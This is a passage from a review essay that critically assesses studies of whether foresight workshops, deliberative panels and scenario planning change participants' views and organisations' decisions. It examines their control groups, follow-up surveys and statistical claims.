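In seven of the 12 chains, one member of each group drew a card instructing them to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This stand-in's pay still came from the current group's money. Groups with a stand-in chose the sustainable option, B, in 21 of 35 cases (60%), compared with 7 of 25 (28%) for groups without one.

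Kamijo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.019, calculated as if the 60 groups were independent. But each group could see the earlier choices in its chain on a whiteboard, and may have copied them. In a comparison of whole chains, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The effect is probably real, but 12 chains are too few to estimate its size precisely.

The stand-ins also seem to have persuaded other members of their groups. By the end of the discussion, 36 of the 67 ordinary members (54%) in groups with a stand-in favoured B, compared with 21 of 75 (28%) in groups without one. Ten of the 33 stand-ins whose views were clear favoured A, so not all of them treated the card as an order to choose B.

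Groups with a stand-in also talked longer, averaging nearly six minutes compared with three and a half. Kamijo and colleagues attribute this to greater disagreement. Any dissenter might therefore have had some effect, whether or not she spoke for the future. The researchers could have tested this by giving one member of each control group a card with instructions to question whatever the others preferred.

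Having a stand-in made the most difference in groups where at least one member was not "prosocial", meaning inclined to cooperate and share equally. Among these groups, 13 of the 21 with a stand-in chose B, while none of the nine without one did. Where all three members were prosocial, about half the groups chose B either way. This result would be useful to organisers, who can't choose participants for their generosity, but it depends on only nine groups without a stand-in. The students also took the personality test after negotiating, so the negotiation may have influenced their answers.

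Kamijo and colleagues warn that the experiment may overstate the effect because the subjects were Japanese students who may have felt obliged to meet the expectations of the professors instructing them. The experiment also measured choices in only one negotiation, so students who argued for the future because a card assigned them that role may not have changed their values.

### Future Design in a Japanese town

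*Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) describes planning workshops in Yahaba, a commuter town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan. Some residents spoke for the present and others for the future. The first group mostly wanted to solve current problems, while the second mostly proposed using resources the town already had. The two groups then negotiated a common plan, with a good deal of conflict at first.

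The organisers had asked people to represent different generations, so it isn't surprising that they proposed different things. Kulha and colleagues also point out that the sample was very small and that the study was not an experiment. What participants thought after they stopped playing the role is more informative. In later interviews, people who had taken part in this type of exercise described holding both viewpoints at once, and the effect seemed to last for some time. They also felt intellectually superior, which is a reason to be careful with their accounts of how much they had changed.

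In early 2017, Yahaba ran another series in which everyone played both parts. Twenty-six residents discussed public housing or public facilities in three sessions about a month apart. They spoke as themselves in January. In February they spoke as citizens of 2050 and wore festival coats to remind them of their role. In March they chose whichever viewpoint they liked. Their questionnaires and worksheets showed a shift in perspective and more self-reflection.

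However, all the groups took the roles in the same order, so by the time they spoke for the future, they had also had a month to think about the subject and a session to practise discussing it. Having half the groups start with the 2050 role would have helped to separate the effect of the role from the effect of practice. Attendance also fell, and only 20 people answered the final questionnaire, so those who found the exercise pointless may have dropped out by then.

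### Imagining 2050 alone

*The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Future Design experiment without discussion, conducted as an online survey of 950 people in Taiwan in late 2021. All respondents first read the same information about climate change. A random half then imagined taking a time machine to Taiwan in 2050 and wrote about the scenery, the air and people's lives. On their "return", they were told that they now represented future generations and that today's emissions would affect the future climate.

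All participants then chose between pairs of policies from a set of five. Four were carbon taxes with different uses for the revenue, and the fifth continued existing policy without a carbon tax. The imagination exercise raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over no tax by 11 to 13 percentage points, depending on the version, with a margin of error of about six points.

Both halves read the same briefing and answered the policy questions only once, and nobody discussed anything. The difference must therefore come from the exercise, unless the two halves differed by chance. But the exercise instructed respondents as well as asking them to imagine. A respondent told to act as a "representative for future generations" may choose the tax because it seems to fit the role, even if she would still vote against it herself. Kuo and colleagues could have checked this by releasing respondents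 from the role and asking what they personally preferred.

Answers in a survey like this can also move without a deep change of mind. Kuo and colleagues randomly varied the order of the rows in the table describing the policies, and this alone shifted support for two of the four tax schemes by about seven points.

A laboratory game that Kuo and colleagues describe better separates role-playing from players' own decisions. Players first took the place of the next generation and said what they wanted from the current one. They then returned to their own position and made a decision that could affect their own pay and other people's. They were 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option than players who had not changed places. Some may only have wanted to be consistent with the request they had just made, but they had money at stake.

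Other trials found more limited effects. In Bangladesh, imaginary future generations had a significant effect in rural areas but little effect in urban ones. In another study, the exercise did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

### Briefing, discussion or being asked twice?

A deliberative panel usually combines a briefing with a discussion and asks people the same questions twice, so any of the three could explain a change in the average answer. In Satakunta, participants received a document about the region's population, economy and environment after answering the first survey. The rise of 0.81 points might have come from reading it, talking to other residents or having a week to think about a question they had never considered. Participants could also have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted, since the whole event was about planning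 for 2050.

Kulha and colleagues conclude that "deliberation as such" made participants more willing to consider future generations. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because it randomly assigned only the time-travel exercise. Every participant read the document and joined a discussion, so there was no comparison group that did neither.

Suppose researchers randomly divided a larger number of volunteers into three groups. The first group only answers the survey twice, and its average on the ten-point question rises by 0.1. The second also reads the briefing, and its average rises by 0.4. The third reads the briefing and attends the assembly, and its average rises by 0.8. Answering the survey twice would then account for 0.1 points of the third group's rise, reading for 0.3 and the assembly for 0.4. This design wouldn't show how discussion affects people who have read nothing, but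 few organisers would want to hold an assembly without a briefing.

A cheaper option is to survey the same participants before the briefing, after it and after the discussion. This would show roughly when opinions changed, but the last survey would also pick up any delayed effect of the reading.

Researchers can also study information without discussion through the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel studies a ballot proposal and writes a short statement for voters who did not attend. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, by Ársælsson and Gastil, analyses knowledge gains across 13 experiments connected with these reviews. If voters can learn the relevant facts from a short statement, an organiser who only wants to inform people may not need a meeting.

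Discussion may matter more for preferences. Kulha and colleagues cite a large experiment in which deliberation made people more supportive of climate policies and more willing to make personal sacrifices, such as paying higher fuel taxes. They also cite research suggesting that people who deliberate alone can become more callous, perhaps because people more easily excuse a selfish choice when nobody else hears their excuses. If so, group discussion may change what people are willing to say in public more than what they want, and researchers would need to collect answers privately to tell the difference.

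Being asked twice is the easiest of these causes to deal with, because doing so requires only a control group. The American deliberative poll America in One Room, for example, had one.

### Would experts respond in the same way?

Organisers of strategy and policy workshops usually invite people for their knowledge or position, so the results for citizens may not apply to these participants. The effect of a briefing is probably the least likely to carry over, because a population forecast for Satakunta may be new to a resident but not to a regional planner. The experts in the American freight workshops also changed their most confident judgements much less often than their other judgements.

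Discussion may also work differently in expert workshops, because someone from a port or an industry association may have an employer's position to defend, while a citizen chosen by lot speaks only for herself. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* compares 22 panels to find out why reasoning improves in some and not in others. The conditions it examines include deliberation by stakeholder groups and the expectation of a vote at the end, both of which are common in expert workshops.

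Taking a future person's viewpoint seems more likely to carry over, since it doesn't depend on participants knowing little about the subject. It might even help experts more than citizens, because it lets someone who normally has to represent an organisation argue for something else. But senior executives may be less willing than students to play a role when a professor asks them to.

There is little direct evidence on professionals. *Designing research strategy and technology innovation for sustainability*, by Hara, Miura and colleagues, applied Future Design to research strategy in metallurgy, but it was a case study.

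An experiment with experts wouldn't be especially hard to arrange. Many workshops already divide participants into small groups, and the organisers could randomly choose which groups have a member who speaks for the future. But a workshop with 30 experts might have only six groups, three of each kind, so researchers would need to combine results from many workshops to detect anything but a very large effect.

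## Studies that returned to participants months or years later

Most of the researchers discussed so far last questioned participants on the day of the event, or a couple of weeks later in the case of the Finnish farmers. That is too soon to tell whether a manager's change of mind will last until a budget decision six months later. Few studies have followed up later. The largest followed people who had spent a weekend discussing American politics. The event was not a foresight workshop, but the study had a control group and its researchers kept in touch with nearly everyone.

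### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. They talked in the same groups of about 13 throughout and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. Before the event and again just before leaving, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without attending.

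*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that Republicans and Democrats started the weekend at opposite extremes on 26 of the proposals, and that the two parties' averages had moved closer together on 20 of them by the end. Some shifts amounted to 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that hostility between the parties also fell a great deal.

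Fishkin and colleagues combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). To see whether changes in opinion lasted, they repeated the questions in July 2020, ten months after the event, and 491 participants answered.

| Issue | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later | Share of shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 29% |
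| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 13% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 96% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| All five | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

About a third of the average shift remained after ten months, and even that seems to disappear after allowing for changes in the control group over the same period. Health care looks like an exception, but the Covid-19 pandemic had begun by then and may have changed people's views on health care whether or not they had been to Dallas. Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party had also faded considerably.

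Fishkin and colleagues expect people to drift back towards their earlier views when they return to their usual friends and news sources. This doesn't trouble them, because they see the weekend as a way to learn what the public thinks once it has heard the arguments. That is a fair defence of a panel that advises a government the following month, but it doesn't apply to the work of Pierre Wack, who wanted Shell's managers to go on seeing the world differently.

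### Votes a year later

In autumn 2020, shortly before the presidential election, 463 participants and 710 members of the control group said how they intended to vote. Among participants, 59.5% chose Joe Biden and 31.3% Donald Trump, a lead of 28.2 points for Biden. In the control group, Biden led by 3.8 points (44.6% to 40.8%). A larger share of participants than of the control group intended to vote for one of the two main candidates (91% versus 86%).

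The weekend's effect on policy opinions had largely faded by July, so its large effect on votes in the autumn is odd. Fishkin and colleagues explain it as a "civic awakening". They argue that the weekend made people more engaged citizens, who then followed the campaign more closely, trusted their own opinions more, learned more about politics and drew on all this when they voted.

One finding supports this fairly well. At the end of the weekend, participants were no better than before at saying which party controlled each house of Congress, but ten months later they were. The event had not covered this, so they had presumably learned it on their own.

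The voting gap is less convincing because the two groups differed from the start. Before the weekend, the control group was already 0.33 points more conservative than the participants, a larger difference than the 0.27 points the weekend moved the participants. The participants also included about 3 percentage points more Democrats and 5 points fewer Republicans. If everyone voted for their own party, that would account for about 8 of the 24 points by which the two gaps differ. People willing to travel to Dallas to talk politics for a weekend are probably unusual in other ways too.

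Fishkin and colleagues tried to allow for this by using the control group to build a model that predicts a person's vote from what was known before the event, including party and opinions of both candidates. When they applied the model to the participants, it was accurate for most of them but underestimated support for Biden among those who had started with policy scores between 3 and 5, just left of centre. The model therefore leaves some of the difference unexplained, but mostly in this group, so the effect on participants as a whole is probably much smaller than the raw gap.

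The proposed mechanism also explains only a little of the result. Fishkin and colleagues estimated how much of the weekend's effect passed through each part of the awakening. The intention to vote rose by about 2.5 percentage points through following the campaign more closely, 1.2 through greater faith in one's own opinions and 0.9 through greater political knowledge. None of the three clearly affected which candidate people intended to choose. Moving left during the weekend did, but it added only 1.8 points to Biden's support (4.9 among people who started just left of centre), compared with a raw difference of about 15 points.

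Fishkin and colleagues treat the change in a person's policy score as a sign of how deeply she deliberated. But their measure counts movement to the left as more deliberation and movement to the right as less, so someone who thought hard and moved right counts as having deliberated less than someone who didn't move. A simpler reading is that people who moved left in 2019 were more likely to vote for the left-wing candidate in 2020. As in the business simulation on strategic inertia, the researchers could not choose who would follow the campaign, and those who did may have been keener to vote anyway.

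The voting results do not seem to depend on people exaggerating. Fishkin and colleagues checked public records after the election and found similar results for people whose votes they could verify.

The weekend probably made some people more interested in politics for at least a year, though most of their new policy opinions faded. A follow-up that only repeated the policy questions would not have detected the increased interest.

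### Drawing a diagram together

Group model building is closer to scenario planning than a weekend of political discussion is, because its stated purpose is to change mental models. Participants, usually managers or officials, work with a facilitator to diagram the causes and effects in a problem they share. At a water company, for example, they might draw an arrow from higher bills to lower water use, another from lower use to lower revenue, and a third from lower revenue back to higher bills.

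Rouwette and Vennix, in *Process and outcomes of modeling*, studied 34 participants in five such projects before and after the sessions. They used a standard psychological theory that people's intentions depend on whether they favour an action, whether they think people who matter to them want it, and whether they feel able to do it. Participants' own views of the actions, their sense of what others wanted, and their intentions all moved toward the group's conclusions, but their sense of being able to act did not change.

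That last result may be due to a flaw in the questionnaire. The two questions about control were meant to measure the same thing, but their reliability before the sessions was only 0.20 out of a possible 1, so the study could easily have missed a real change. Rouwette and Vennix had no control group. They argued that it is impossible to find a second group with an equally complex and urgent problem and similar relations between the people involved.

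In *Modeling as persuasion* (2011), Rouwette, Korzilius and colleagues extended the work to seven projects and again found changes in attitudes, perceived expectations and intentions. They also found that participants often did not realise their mental models had changed. If so, asking people whether a workshop changed their minds may miss real effects as well as record effects that did not happen.

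Scott, Cavana and Cameron's *Evaluating long-term impact of qualitative system dynamics workshops on participant mental models* reports a New Zealand study that followed up with participants after a year. Four groups of officials from a large government department planned how to carry out its new strategy. Each group met for three hours and then for another two hours a week later. The department then went through a merger and dropped the plans, so the researchers could see whether opinions lasted when the organisation did not act on them.

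Before and after the first workshop, the officials had listed the most important actions for achieving their part of the strategy. A year later, Scott and colleagues asked 30 of them the same question. Of the actions they listed this time, 48% matched their list from after the workshop, 16% matched their list from before it, and 36% were new.

The researchers also gave each official a shuffled list of her own earlier answers to rank by importance, without telling her that she had written them. On a scale from −1 (least important) to 1 (most important), answers written after the workshop averaged 0.20, and those written before it averaged −0.19. The test is clever because a participant can't rank answers to please the hosts if she doesn't know which ones they hope she will prefer.

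Scott and colleagues tested whether the later answers were just better written by having the officials rank answers from a workshop they had not attended. The officials only slightly preferred the later ones, a difference that could easily be chance, so their preference for their own later answers seems to come from having taken part. It could still be partly familiarity, since they had spent five hours discussing the ideas behind those answers. The result is also less certain than the reported p-value of below 0.01 implies, because the paper gives two different counts of the people who preferred their later answers. One is 19 of 27, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty, and the other is 23 of 30, which would happen about one time in two hundred.

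The officials' answers had also become more alike. The average action appeared on 1.8 people's lists before the workshop, 4.3 afterwards and 4.1 a year later, which suggests that 95% of the convergence had lasted. But people wrote longer lists a year later, and longer lists overlap more. By Scott and colleagues' other measure, which divides by the total number of answers, 54% of the convergence had lasted.

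O'Neill, Keith and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?*, reviewed 32 studies and noted that people in a group may come to agree because they understand each other or merely because they conform. Conformity is a less likely explanation here, since the officials answered individually, a year later, when nobody was pressing for the plans.

However, ten of the 30 participants had since attended other workshops with the same method and facilitator, as Scott points out in *Mechanisms for Understanding Mental Model Change in Group Model Building*. The conference paper describes the changes as lasting in the absence of reinforcement. The journal version, *Evaluating immediate and long-term impacts of qualitative group model building workshops* (2013), more cautiously refers to a "relative absence" of reinforcement.

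### What people remember

Seventeen of the 30 New Zealand officials could barely remember the workshop, and two described things that had not happened in it. Only six recalled changing their own views, but 14 thought other people had come to agree with them.

Scott and colleagues attributed this to hindsight bias, people's tendency to assume they have always thought what they think now. Participants' recollections are therefore poor evidence of a workshop's effect, because they can overstate or understate it. Farmers in Mali may have credited the scenario workshop with changes that came from other projects, while officials in New Zealand gave a workshop no credit for changes that were evident in what they had written by hand.

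The same problem affects explanations of why people changed. When Scott asked the officials what had been useful, many mentioned the shared diagram, which let everyone see their ideas being used. He concludes that this best fits the theory that a diagram builds trust and agreement because everyone can alter it. He may be right, but his conclusion depends on the accounts of people most of whom had forgotten the process. One dissenting official told Scott that the group had no way to check whether its conclusions were correct.

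Memory is even less reliable after five years. For *Revisiting past participants*, Hughes and Warburton (2012) sent an online survey to participants in three British public dialogues held in 2007, on brain science and drugs, human-animal embryos for research, and future technologies. Sciencewise, the national centre for public dialogue on science policy, had helped fund all three. Of the 16 people who replied, 14 said the experience had made them more likely to do something similar again, and the other two said they were already involved.

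The actions of the 16 were less impressive. Eight had talked to others about the issue and four had found out more about it. Two had looked for other ways to get involved in it, and one had looked for opportunities on other issues. People who say they are more likely to take part, but have not looked for a chance to do so in five years, may only mean that they would say yes if invited.

Hughes and Warburton cite *Social learning from public engagement* by Bull, Petts and Evans (2008) as one of the few longer-term studies. The researchers interviewed people years after they had taken part in waste planning in Hampshire, England. Such interviews can show what people remember and how they now explain it, but not where they learned it. A resident who can explain how an incinerator works may have learned it in the meetings or from local news in the years since.

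Recollections are more useful when someone can check them. If a participant says she joined a recycling committee because of a workshop, the committee's minutes will show whether and when she joined. Researchers will still have to rely on her own account of why she joined, although an interview recorded before the workshop would show whether she was already planning to.

### Who is left to ask

The studies differ enormously in how many people they managed to reach.

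| Study | Delay | Participants reached | Comparison group | How much of the change remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, policy opinions | 10 months | 491 of 523 (94%) | Voters who stayed at home | A third, or about none after allowing for the control group |
| America in One Room, voting intentions | 1 year | 463 of 523 (89%) | Voters who stayed at home | No immediate effect to compare with |
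| New Zealand officials | 1 year | 30 of 52 (58%) | None, but a test with other groups' answers | 54% or 95% of the convergence |
| Farmers and officials in Mali | 1 year | 26 of 38 (68%) | None | Unknown, as there were no earlier interviews |
| British public dialogues | 5 years | 16 of 310 who had agreed to further contact (5%) | None | Unknown |

In the British survey, 310 people had agreed to further contact, but only 195 had given an email address, and 123 of the invitations arrived. The share of the 310 who had become more willing to take part could be anywhere from 5% (14 people), if none of those who didn't reply had, to 99%, if all of them had. Two people wrote back that they couldn't remember the event well enough to answer, and some of those who didn't reply may also have forgotten it.

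Dropout can make a fading effect look permanent. Suppose 100 people rate their support for a new reservoir before and after a workshop. Fifty of them are enthusiasts whose ratings rise by 2 points, and the other 50 don't change, so the average rise is 1 point. A year later the enthusiasts' ratings are only 1.2 points above where they started, so the true average rise is 0.6. But enthusiasts are more likely to answer surveys. If 45 of them reply and only nine of the others do, the average rise among those who reply is still 1 point (45 × 1.2 / 54), and the evaluator reports that the whole effect has lasted when it has shrunk by 40%.

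She can avoid this mistake by checking how much the same 54 people changed at first. Their average rise was 1.67 points (45 × 2 / 54), so a fall to 1 point means the effect has faded. But if the enthusiasts who lost interest don't reply, those who do will show little or no fading, and no comparison within that group can correct for this.

The best protection against bias from dropout is to lose few participants. Fishkin and colleagues missed only 32 of their 523 participants in July 2020, too few to have changed the results much. They also found that the differences in background between participants and the control group stayed about the same from one survey to the next. The merger in New Zealand may have affected the results more, since Scott and colleagues could interview only people who still worked for the department.

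### What might make a change last

Organisers usually recommend more than one session, some later use of the results, and contact between participants afterwards. None of these studies tested any of these measures by giving it to some groups and not others.

The case for repeated sessions rests mostly on common sense. The residents of Yahaba met three times over about two months, and the New Zealand officials met twice in a week, but neither study had a group that met only once for comparison. Less committed participants may also drop out when there are more sessions, as perhaps happened in Yahaba.

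In *Group Model Building Interventions*, Herrera, McCardle-Keurentjes and Videira advise organisers to plan follow-up activities and warn that a one-off session is unlikely to have much impact unless it is part of an organisation's regular strategy work. One of their participants said the group had got good ideas from the workshop but had no plan for acting on them. The New Zealand study partly contradicts this advice, because the officials' opinions lasted even though the department abandoned the plans. Follow-up may matter more for action than for opinions. Rouwette and Vennix found that participants changed their behaviour where they had adequate support for implementation, but they compared only a handful of projects, which differed in many other ways.

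Participants seem to rarely stay in touch unless someone arranges it. Only one of the 16 people in the British survey had kept in touch with someone they met, although 13 said that the chance of follow-up discussions would encourage them to take part again. The farmers and officials in Mali kept in touch more, but they lived in the same district and often had practical reasons to phone each other.

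This would be fairly easy to test. The organisers could have invited a random half of the roughly 40 small groups of voters in Dallas to a monthly video call. If those groups had kept more of their new opinions than the others by July, the calls would probably be the reason, although a further trial would be needed to tell whether the friendships or the extra discussion was responsible.

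## Whether organisations and governments decided differently

The best-known evidence that scenarios change decisions is a story about Shell. In 1972 Wack's team showed its managers scenarios in which the price of oil rose sharply. In October 1973 Arab producers began an embargo, and by January the price had roughly quadrupled. In the popular version, Shell's managers were ready while their rivals were not, and Shell rose from one of the weaker of the seven big oil companies to one of the strongest.

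In *The field of scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo call Shell's work the first documented use of scenarios in business. The team almost certainly presented its scenarios before the embargo, but it is much less clear which decisions the scenarios changed. The main account is Wack's own, published 12 years after the embargo. By his estimate, most of Shell's decision centres did not act on the scenarios at first, and any oil company would have changed its plans once the price had quadrupled. To credit the scenarios, a historian would need to find decisions that Shell made between the 1972 presentations and October 1973, and show that similar companies without scenarios decided differently.

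Even a well-documented success would be weak evidence, because people retell successes and forget the rest. Suppose 50 large companies each write a set of scenarios, and each set has an independent 5% chance of including one that resembles a shock in the next few years. The chance that at least one company appears to have foreseen a shock is then 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), even if no scenario ever changes a decision.

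Phadnis and colleagues retell two similar stories. In the first, managers at the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios around 2001. One of these, a deregulated global market called "Brave New World", reportedly convinced them to invest in retail outlets. Scenario planning is supposed to favour plans that work in several futures, so a decision prompted by one scenario is an odd example of its success. In the second story, a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was Enron survived Enron's collapse because its managers had considered scenarios and reduced their dependence on the company. But managers with a single sponsor have an obvious reason to look for others, even without scenarios.

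### Managers who saw the threat and carried on

Strategic inertia is common, and *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) reviews several examples. Managers of Scottish knitwear firms, asked to name their serious competitors, named almost only other Scottish firms, although Scotland makes less than 5% of the world's knitwear. A study of two railway companies over 25 years found that the survivor changed its strategy as conditions changed, while the other made no fundamental change until it was nearly bankrupt.

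In 2002 Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright described a scenario workshop that failed to change the strategy of a company they call Beta Co., even though that strategy was not working. They had interviewed nine senior managers, one of whom said that if the company went on as it was, "in 10 years from now we won't be here". Others saw no hurry, or thought the decision belonged to the board. During the workshop, the managers concluded that new technology would certainly replace their main product eventually. But none of the alternative strategies they came up with worked well across the scenarios, so the company kept its existing one.

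Hodgkinson and Wright explain this with a theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. In this theory, people facing a difficult decision ask themselves four questions in turn, and their behaviour depends on which one they first answer no to.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Are the risks serious if we don't change? | They carry on, under little stress |
| Are the risks serious if we do change? | They change, under little stress |
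| Can we realistically hope to find something better? | They avoid the decision |
| Do we have enough time to look for it? | They panic |

People who answer yes to all four search carefully for a better option. Those who avoid the decision may postpone it, pass it to someone else or exaggerate the merits of the current plan. A frightening scenario makes managers more likely to answer yes to the first question, but that helps little if they answer no to the third. Wright and colleagues think this happened at Beta, where the scenarios revived a worry that the managers had been avoiding. The theory also fits the business simulation in which players who came to believe in a new strategy were more likely to switch.

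However, the workshop may not have failed. If no alternative held up across the scenarios, keeping the strategy may have been the right decision. Wright and colleagues count an exercise as a success if managers change strategy without much conflict, so a workshop could not count as a success if the company rightly kept its strategy. Some of the supposed avoidance may also have been sound judgement. Several managers expected the main product to sell for at least another ten years, which could have been a reasonable forecast.

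### One chief executive and five doubters

O'Keefe and Wright (2010), in *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, describe a clearer failure at a company that made electronic controls for specialised engines. The company planned to raise its output from about 20,000 units a year to 100,000, mainly to serve one customer. The investment prospectus included a forecast that the company would control 87% of the world market, and most of the prospectus's data came from that customer. By August 2005 the customer had cut its forecast from 5,000 units a month to 2,700. The directors agreed to use scenarios to decide how far to expand.

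O'Keefe and Wright interviewed six directors and sent them a 22-page report of what they had said, without names. Everyone except the chief executive had described the current strategy as risky. Four of the six, including the chief executive, then dropped out. The two who stayed helped build four scenarios, which showed that the expansion was fragile and that other options were better. The company still did not change its strategy. By January 2006 two of the directors had left and two others had, in effect, lost their rank.

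Soon after the exercise, the customer refused to sign a contract, and it eventually said it wanted no more units. The company halted the expansion and lost about $7 million in equipment deposits, and the chief executive resigned. The customer later placed a limited order because its other suppliers had let it down.

Five of the six directors at this company already doubted the plan, so a survey of their beliefs would have been a poor predictor of what the company did. Even when the report showed the directors that their colleagues shared their doubts, they dispersed instead of pressing for change together.

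We can learn less about scenarios from this case, because the exercise stalled before anyone had written one. The report on the interviews seems to have driven the directors away, and six people who work together can probably guess who said what. The timing was also bad, because the parent company was selling its most profitable division and the directors were unsure of their own jobs. O'Keefe and Wright wonder whether they should have kept the interview notes to themselves and gone straight to building scenarios.

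The paper's conclusion that there was "no change in strategy at all" may be slightly too strong, because its timeline seems to show the announced budget for the expansion shrinking from $45 million to $10 million. But the customer's falling forecasts would explain that cut without the scenarios.

### Can interviews predict which companies will listen?

Wright and colleagues contrast Beta with a successful case, a whisky bottler in Glasgow. Its managers initially wanted to bottle 25% more. Over three workshops, they realised that they were carrying other companies' risks, because they paid for large stocks of empty bottles and labels and kept rearranging production to meet late orders. They had considered this flexibility their great strength. They decided that the bottler should manage the supply chain for its whole parent group, and 18 months later a director said it was doing so.

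This was a large decision, but the only evidence that the company carried it out is one interview with someone who had been involved. Nobody measured whether the company did better as a result. The scenarios may also explain only part of the decision. In the second workshop, before the managers had built any scenarios, an invited outsider questioned their assumptions, and one manager said he was depressed to realise how badly their customers were treating them. The scenarios then added the worry that distributors would become more powerful.

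Wright and colleagues argue that interviews beforehand can show whether a company is receptive. They asked the whisky managers the seven questions that Hodgkinson and Wright had asked at Beta, on topics such as major decisions ahead and what a good or bad future would look like. They then sorted the relevant quotations into categories based on Janis and Mann's theory.

| What the quotation suggested | Beta | Whisky bottler |
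|---|---|---|
| The current strategy is risky | 12% | 23% |
| The current strategy is safe | 0% | 40% |
| There is no realistic hope of a better one | 16% | 1% |
| Postponing the decision | 16% | 2% |
| Passing it to someone else | 6% | 7% |
| Exaggerating the merits of the current strategy | 11% | 4% |
| Poor use of information or poor contingency planning | 29% | 13% |

The three kinds of avoidance make up 33% of the quotations at Beta and 13% at the bottler. Wright and colleagues suggest that a facilitator who hears a lot of avoidance in the interviews should expect trouble and reconsider whether and how to proceed.

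The idea is plausible and would be useful, but two cases can't establish it. With one success and one failure, any measure that differs between the companies has an even chance of pointing in the predicted direction. Wright and colleagues also seem to have sorted the whisky quotations to explain an outcome they already knew. They accept that the companies differed in other ways, such as leadership and market power, and describe their study as building a theory rather than testing one.

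The theory could also have explained the opposite result, in which the whisky bottler ignored its scenarios. The interviews showed that many of its managers thought their strategy was safe, and according to Janis and Mann such people carry on as before. Wright and colleagues compare this to strategic inertia. A simpler explanation is that the bottler had an easier problem, since its managers could find an attractive alternative and Beta's could not.

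The engine company's directors showed all three kinds of avoidance, and their exercise failed, as the theory predicts. But O'Keefe and Wright did this analysis afterwards, and they say they have "no clear answer" to whether they could have predicted the outcome. In a proper test, researchers would score the interviews at several dozen companies, write down their predictions before the workshops start, and have others judge what happened.

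### Leaders absorbed in the distant future

Scenario work might also influence leaders too much. *Scenario Planning, Strategic Practice and Top Management Team Hyperopia* describes the managers of "Defenserve", a British company that provided engineering services to the armed forces, at a site with about 1,200 employees. "Hyperopia" means long-sightedness. The researchers spent 18 months there, attending and sometimes leading meetings. The managers used scenarios heavily and had clear views of where the company should be five to 50 years ahead, but they showed little interest in how the site was running. More than 80% of its strategic initiatives had failed over the previous decade, and staffing costs were an estimated 25% over budget.

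The researchers suspect a vicious circle, in which scenario work makes leaders more absorbed in the distant future and such leaders then choose more scenario work. They leave open which came first. Other explanations seem at least as good. Half of the managers had come from the armed forces and were used to people obeying orders, and contracts lasting 10 to 15 years had kept the company comfortable for decades. It is also hard to say whether an 80% failure rate is unusually high without a similar company that did no scenario work for comparison.

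Their second case is British Aluminium, which relied on its friends in government and agreed to power a new smelter from a nuclear station that was much delayed. The smelter closed after ten years. The company made a costly misjudgement about the future, but the researchers don't describe any formal scenario exercise in this case, so it provides little evidence about what such exercises do.

### Do companies that practise foresight earn more?

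Case studies can't show how often foresight helps, so some researchers have compared many companies. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that companies that used scenario planning grew faster and had higher profits and returns on capital. But success could easily have led to the scenario planning, since thriving companies can better afford to send managers to workshops.

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, measured companies' foresight first and their performance seven years later. In autumn 2008 they surveyed large European companies, 83 of which gave usable answers. They measured how well developed each company's foresight was, and judged how much it needed from how complex and changeable its surroundings were. Foresight matched need in 36% of the companies, exceeded it in 16% and fell short in 48%.

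In 2015 the matched companies had an average profit margin of 16%, compared with 12% for companies in general. The market value of those that were publicly listed had risen by 75%, compared with 25% for the whole sample. Matched companies made up 63% of the best performers in their industries and 24% of the worst.

These differences are large, but they come from small samples. Rohrbeck and Kum had profit figures for 70 companies and market values for 42. Instead of using a standard statistical test, they counted any difference of more than 15 percentage points as significant. Judging from the published percentages, they compared about 16 of the best performers with about 17 of the worst. Between groups of that size, chance alone would produce a gap of 15 points about one time in three. It would produce the actual gap of 39 points less often, with a p-value of roughly 0.04.

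To check for reverse causation, Rohrbeck and Kum looked at performance in 2008. If success led companies to do more foresight, the best performers that year should already have been better prepared than the worst, but they were less well prepared. This makes the simplest form of reverse causation unlikely.

Between 2008 and 2015, 40% of the matched companies moved up in their industry's rankings, compared with 9% of the others. But companies near the bottom have more room to rise, and many would have recovered without any foresight. Similarly, companies whose shares had collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis had more market value to regain. Recovery doesn't explain why so many matched companies finished above their rivals, but a third factor might. For example, a struggling company may hire a new chief executive who starts a foresight unit and also cuts costs.

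The questionnaire also covered much more than foresight workshops. Some of its questions were about whether people in the company shared information freely and challenged basic assumptions, which are signs of good management in general. Rohrbeck and Kum did not take account of past performance, research spending or ownership, and they recommend that future studies do so.

Even at face value, the results don't show that more foresight is better. A company in a stable industry could count as matched while doing very little foresight. The companies that did more than they needed did worst on market value, which fell by 6%. *Ways to take action*, a summary of the study by the business school EDHEC, quotes Rohrbeck's explanation that companies too focused on the future lose touch with the present. This resembles what the researchers saw at Defenserve, but only a handful of the companies that did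 too much foresight must have been listed. The Association of Professional Futurists, whose members have an obvious interest in the main result, gave the paper an award in 2018.

### Governments and backcasting projects

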